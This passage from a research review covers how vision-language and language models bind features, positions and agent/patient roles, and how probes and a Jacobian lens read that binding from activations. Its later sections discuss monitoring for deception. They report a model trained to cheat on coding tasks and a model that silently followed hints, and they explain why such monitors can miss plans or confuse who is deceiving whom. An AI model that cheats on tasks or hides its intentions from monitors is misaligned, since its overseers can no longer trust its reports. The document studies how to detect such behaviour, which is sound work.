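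*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible reason. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vectors for two objects are more similar if the objects share a colour or a shape. When the model searched for a particular coloured letter, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared one of the target's features. A query for a green T partly matches every green letter and every T, so those letters compete with the target.

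### Where the position comes from

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that the vision encoder and the language model both create position IDs, but that the encoder's signal matters more. It tested five models on simple images of three items in a row or column, with questions such as which colour is to the left of the green square.

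In the first experiment, linear probes trained on the encoder's output could tell almost perfectly whether an object in a new image was on the left, in the middle or on the right. Their predictions for empty background patches were also consistent, dividing the image into strips around the objects. We'd expect such strips if each patch records its own location, even when it contains no object.

The background affected the answers. Cui and colleagues replaced the vectors of a red square on the left of one image with those of a red square on the right of another, and did the reverse on the other side. This changed the position information but not the colours. Replacing only the squares' patches did not reliably change the model's answer, but when they replaced the whole strips, including the background, the model named the square on the opposite side.

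To find the language model's contribution, they removed the encoder's position signal by giving every square the vectors of a same-coloured square that had appeared alone in the centre of an image, and taking the background from an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance. Replacing only the squares' vectors now did change the answer, in roughly layers 11 to 20. The language model had apparently marked the squares with its own order, which can serve as a backup.

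The results of Cui and colleagues are consistent with those of Assouel and colleagues, who redirected the same model by changing only the objects' patches. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys in all the layers where the model retrieves features. Cui and colleagues replaced the vectors at one layer at a time, so later layers could still use position information from the background.

Cui and colleagues also tried to reduce the models' errors on ordinary photographs by strengthening the encoder's signal. The task was to identify how two objects were arranged, for example whether one was left or right of the other. The researchers added the probes' directions to every image patch and compared the results with those from adding random directions.

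| Model | Original accuracy | Errors corrected by position directions | Errors corrected by random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 53% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 54.5% | 13.1% |

The position directions clearly have a larger effect than random ones. The size of the improvement is less certain, because these figures use a separate strength for each question. The reported accuracies after the change, 72 and 82 per cent, also equal the original score plus the corrected errors, so they don't seem to subtract any right answers that the change made wrong. Cui and colleagues report that the improvement persisted when they chose the strength using other images.

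It's also unclear why the method works. As Cui and colleagues describe it, they add the same vectors to every patch, which doesn't increase the difference between patches on the left and patches on the right. Directions for left and right also corrected errors about above and below almost as often as vertical directions did (33 and 35 per cent). They take this as a sign that the model uses one code for order in both dimensions, but the added vectors might instead make the language model more sensitive to layout in general.

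### Pointing to one object at a time

A model can also avoid mixing up objects by processing them separately. Some vision-language models learn to write each object's coordinates before answering. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied one such model, Molmo-7B, and found that its attention concentrates on an object while it writes that object's coordinates, although training never specified where it should attend.

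Attention matched the coordinates most closely in layer 19, where the researchers identified a set of "search heads". When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they inserted the pattern for an earlier object instead, the model didn't start again from that object. The model seems to track its progress through the sequence as well as where it is attending.

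Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B either to answer directly or to point to each object, name its colour and shape, and then answer. Both versions learned to search for a single target almost perfectly, but only the pointing version worked when the image contained several targets. After training on images of up to ten objects, the pointing version could also count 11 to 15 objects, whereas the direct version's accuracy fell to zero.

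Pointing also puts the results into the text, where the model can bind them like any other words. But this training requires examples with every object's coordinates and features, which are easy to generate for artificial images and much harder to obtain for general use.

### Objects in video

None of these studies tested whether a model can follow an object from one video frame to the next, which Sabri and colleagues suggest as future work. Their moving zebra comes closest, but the network processed each image separately and never had to match the zebra in one image to the zebra in another.

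Location works well as a tag within one image because two objects rarely occupy the same place. In a video, an object's location changes while its identity stays the same. Researchers could usefully test how a model handles this by showing it two identical balls that cross paths, then asking which one started on the left. A model that tags the balls only by their current location would get this wrong. To answer correctly, a model would have to update the tag as each ball moves or connect the locations across frames. Researchers could then swap the balls' tags halfway through the video and check whether the answer changes.

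## Reading out who did what to whom from activations

One practical reason to read a model's activations is to detect harmful intent before the model acts. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, point out that much of the information a monitor needs is relational. A model that plans to deceive its user and a user who plans to deceive the model involve the same four concepts (model, user, plan, deceive), but only the first case is a reason to stop the model. A list of the active concepts would be the same for both.

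### Assembling statements from probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a two-part readout that outputs whole statements, such as lives(Alice, France). They tested it mainly on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions.

The first is a set of four ordinary concept probes, one each for names (60), countries (16), foods (41) and occupations (14). At each token, a probe outputs one of its words or "none". The country probe's direction for France, for example, is the average activation for France minus the average over all 16 countries.

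The second part is a score for how strongly two tokens are bound. For each country, food or occupation in the text, the method picks the name with the highest binding score. It doesn't have to detect the relation because the kind of word implies it, so a country always means "lives in" and an occupation always means "works as".

The binding score relies on binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt's method could swap two tags, but it couldn't show whether a given name and country match. To find the directions that tags occupy, Feng and colleagues erased the tags and looked for changes that restored the pairing:

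1. In a text with two people and two countries, they moved both names' tags to their midpoint and did the same for the countries. The model could then only guess who lived where.
2. They added a small vector x to the first name and subtracted it from the second. They did the same to the countries with another vector, y.
3. They measured F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer for the two people.

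F should rise above 0.5 only if x and y match like the two halves of a tag. If F is approximately 0.5 + xᵀHy, the matrix H records how well every direction for names matches every direction for countries. Feng and colleagues calculated H by differentiating F once with respect to x and once with respect to y. They then kept the 50 strongest directions out of 5,120. The binding score of tokens s and t is

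d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

where zₛ and zₜ are the tokens' activations, the columns of U are the 50 directions and S contains their strengths.

As a check, Feng and colleagues swapped these 50 coordinates between two names in texts about three people. The model exchanged those two people's countries, whichever two they were, even though H came from texts about only two people. A subspace trained by gradient descent to produce such swaps failed for the second and third person. The binding score, however, didn't clearly separate the second person from the third, and Feng and colleagues consider it too noisy for texts about more than two people.

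### Accuracy, and answers that contradict the text

Feng and colleagues tested the probes on texts that each gave six facts about two people. Some texts were simple templates, some were short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and some were Spanish translations of those stories. The table compares how often the probes got all six facts right with how often the model did when asked about each one.

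| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% |
| English story | 93% | 55% |
| Spanish story | 40% | 26% |
| Template, after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 98% |
| English story, after the same instruction | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish story, after the same instruction | 6% | 24% |
| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 9% |

Getting all six right is a strict standard, so Feng and colleagues also divided the number of correct statements by the number of distinct statements across the output and the true set. On this measure, the probes scored 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78 on the three kinds of ordinary text, and 0.68 on the model trained to answer wrongly. Replacing the binding subspace with a random one lowered the score on templates to 0.33. Assigning all six attributes to one person would also score 0.33, so the concept probes alone don't recover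 which attributes belong to whom.

Many of the errors in Spanish come from misrecognising words rather than from binding. The food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58 per cent of Spanish stories. If the four probes made mistakes independently, all of them would be right in about 35 per cent of stories, not far above the 26 per cent that the whole method achieved.

Gender stereotypes affected the binding scores less than they affected the model's answers, but the scores were still less accurate on texts that contradicted a stereotype than on texts that matched one. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model binds and how it answers.

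These results show that a model's activations can contain the right pairing even when its answer is wrong. They are weaker evidence that the probes could expose a hidden intention. A model that follows the instruction to answer the opposite needs the true fact to avoid it, so we'd expect its activations to contain that fact. The text also states every fact that the probes recover, so an unmodified model could have found them by reading it, whereas a plan to deceive someone may not appear in any text.

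### Order, and which way a relation runs

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a binding ID records only position in the list. Some texts introduced Alice and Bob as friends and then continued, "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France," so the first country belongs to the second person. If binding IDs recorded only order, the probes should always get such texts wrong. They were right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for assigning each country at random. In most of the failures, the probes gave both countries to the same person. When Feng and colleagues required a different person for each country, accuracy rose to 76 per cent, against a chance level of 50 per cent. The subspace therefore seems to contain both the order and the actual pairing.

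A more serious limit for monitoring is that the binding score is symmetric, so d(s, t) equals d(t, s). That doesn't matter for Alice and France, because only one of them can live in the other. But the score for "model" and "user" would be the same whichever was deceiving the other. The method would need another signal to tell the agent (the one acting) from the patient (the one acted on). Feng and colleagues leave this kind of binding, between roles and fillers, to future work.

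### A direction for every word

Propositional probes need a list of words and relations in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which covers every token in a model's vocabulary without labelled examples. The lens assigns each token a direction based on how activations affect the model's output.

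Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream at a middle layer. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final vectors at that position and the ones after it. The Jacobian is the matrix that relates a small change in the middle to the resulting change at the end. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for t′ ≥ t

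Here h_t is the middle-layer vector at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same or a later position. The model's matrix W_U converts a final vector into a score for each token. The row for "spider" in the product W_U J is therefore the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. To read an activation h, the lens computes W_U J h, with a rescaling step in between, and outputs a short list of the highest-scoring tokens.

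Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by adding a small number of them, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It isn't a subspace in the usual sense, because the directions being added can change from one activation to the next.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical concept's vector, but that part strongly affected what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part of the item's vector for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest of the vector.

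Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens does not show binding. If it returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader learns that these concepts are present but not how they fit together. They think the model may well impose further structure that the lens cannot detect. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that the model might have separate representations for a dog as agent and a dog as patient. The lens would miss this distinction because it has directions only for tokens, and no token means "dog as agent".

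The averaging is also a reason to expect the lens to miss binding IDs. A tag has no fixed content, so its effect on any particular word would largely cancel out over 1,000 texts, even if the model relied on the tag in every one.

### Testing the lens for agents and patients

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the J-space contains roles in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last was trained to follow instructions. Their 2,400 sentences used three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in several constructions. Each noun appeared as agent and as patient, and both before and after the other noun, so word order alone didn't reveal its role.

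The experiment used linear probes to tell whether a chosen noun was the agent or the patient, based on the vector at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through the layers. It compared probes on the whole residual stream, its J-space part (made from 16 lens directions), the remainder without that part, and a random 16-dimensional subspace. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe reads from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
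|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Stream without its J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The role is easy to decode from the whole stream, and removing the J-space part hardly makes a difference. The J-space part alone does slightly worse than random directions. Dawlah and colleagues also used probes that multiply coordinates together, since a linear probe might miss roles stored as products, as in a tensor product representation. These probes did no better on the J-space in the two models for which they report the scores.

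The high scores in the first row don't show that the models have a general direction for "agent". When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs of nouns and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the whole stream, well below chance. They attribute this to the design of the test. Part of the problem may be that the probe must report the role of one noun in the pair, but nothing at the end of the sentence indicates which noun the researchers chose. The probe can learn their choice from other examples only if it was trained on that pair. This would explain accuracy near chance, but not below it.

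Reading the vector at the noun avoids the ambiguity. The whole stream still did better there, scoring 0.594 to 0.644 on new pairs, compared with 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space part. But a probe that is right about 60 per cent of the time wouldn't be much use as a monitor.

Other evidence suggests that role information is easier to access in some parts of a model than in others. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined four language models in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They found little evidence of agent and patient roles in any subset of hidden units, but some attention heads captured the roles robustly, regardless of syntax. A monitor might therefore have to examine which tokens attend to each other as well as the vector at one token.

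### Changing the answer without changing the roles

A model could use information in the J-space that the probes failed to decode, so Dawlah and colleagues also intervened. For each noun, they found a direction that makes the model more likely to choose that noun when asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" In Gemma-3-12B, adding the direction raised the noun's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other noun's) by 0.94. Subtracting it lowered them by 0.99, and a random direction of the same length had almost no effect. Gemma-3-27B-IT also responded to such directions, but Qwen did not.

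Pushing "doctor" towards agent could make the model more likely to output "doctor" regardless of who treated whom. Dawlah and colleagues therefore compared sentences in which the doctor is the agent with sentences in which the doctor is the patient. A general preference for the word should shift the answers equally in both cases. If the intervention changed the roles, it should have more effect where the doctor is the patient, narrowing the gap between the two.

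Pushing the activations didn't narrow the gap. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave a score of −0.18, where a positive score would mean a narrower gap. A control push along the direction for a noun that wasn't in the sentence, such as "chef", gave −0.22. The other two models also showed no effect beyond the control's. This isn't surprising, because the researchers calculated the direction from its effect on the two nouns' scores. It is built much like the difference between the nouns' lens directions, which also measure how activations make the model output a word.

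It's also unclear whether the interventions were strong enough to change the roles. To check their method, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the lens components of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the substitute. The probability of the substitute rose by less than 0.005 in every model, well below the 0.05 minimum they had set. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps often worked in Claude, but those swaps changed every token position, while Dawlah and colleagues changed one position in one layer. The failure to steer the roles is therefore weak evidence that the J-space plays no part in binding.

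### Removing the lens directions

Dawlah and colleagues then deleted the part of the stream along the ten most active lens directions and measured how much this weakened the model's answers about roles. To isolate the damage specific to binding, they subtracted the damage to a second task, in which the model had to identify the participant who matched a professional description.

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, deleting these directions at the noun reduced accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on the second task stayed at 92 per cent. The damage specific to binding was 0.275, compared with 0.006 for random directions. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. One was the R-lens, which *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) describes as the same lens with its calculation modified to give clearer readings in early layers. Deleting the directions at the end of the sentence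 did no damage.

This is evidence that the model needs something in the J-space to assign roles, even if the roles themselves aren't stored there. One candidate is grammar, since the most active lens words in this model included "Passive". A reader who can't tell that a sentence is passive will confuse the agent with the patient. If that explains the damage, it should have been worse on passive sentences than on active ones.

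Qwen showed no such damage. Dawlah and colleagues count Gemma-3-12B as another negative result, but its score at the noun was 0.273, almost the same as the larger model's. They discounted this score because the second task was not of comparable difficulty, and deleting random directions also scored 0.101. These problems make the result inconclusive rather than negative. It is also unclear whether Gemma-3-27B-IT differs because of its size or its instruction training, since no other model in the study had both.

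### Readers that write sentences

One alternative is to train a model to describe activations in prose, since a sentence can express who deceives whom. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two such methods. A natural language autoencoder has one model that writes a short text about an activation and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. An activation oracle is a version of the monitored model trained to answer questions about activations, such as what a hidden instruction was.

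An English description of deception usually has to name a deceiver, whether or not the activation contains that information, so the model writing the description might supply the likelier one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) gives reason to worry about this. In natural language autoencoders trained on three open models, the explanations made more claims that the original text didn't support as the reconstructions improved, though a modified training method limited the increase. Dawlah and colleagues suggest testing these autoencoders on agents and patients too. A good test would use pairs of sentences with the roles reversed and check whether the descriptions reverse as well.

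### What a monitor can learn from a list of words

A list of words can reveal a problem even when a model's output looks normal. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave it ordinary programming requests and read the activations at the word "I" at the start of its response. The list included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", which were essentially absent from the list for a version of the model without the harmful training.

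But similar words also appear when someone else is doing the deceiving. Dehaene and Naccache note in their commentary that when Claude received fabricated search results, the lens returned "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which presumably described the material Claude was reading. Words like "fake" and "fraud" can therefore indicate either that the model is being deceptive or that it has noticed a deception.

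The position of the reading and a comparison with other models provide some of the missing information. Words about trickery are more likely to concern the model's own behaviour if they appear at the start of its response to a harmless request than if they appear at a suspicious search result. This is an inference from context, though, and it is harder to make when a conversation involves deception on both sides.

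Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, considers the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and expects many false alarms if people use it to monitor for deception. A commenter on the review had tested a lens on a version of Qwen2.5-7B that silently followed hints. The lens raised no false alarms above chance on control inputs. It scored 0.746 at detecting the behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies in the transcript, but this difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

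The absence of worrying words is not good evidence of safety either. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. A plan may depend on a concept with no single-token name, and a model may carry out a well-practised behaviour without using the J-space at all. If a monitor finds "deceive", "user" and "model" together, the list doesn't show whether the model is deceiving the user or the user is deceiving the model, but it is a reason to read the transcript and test the model further.
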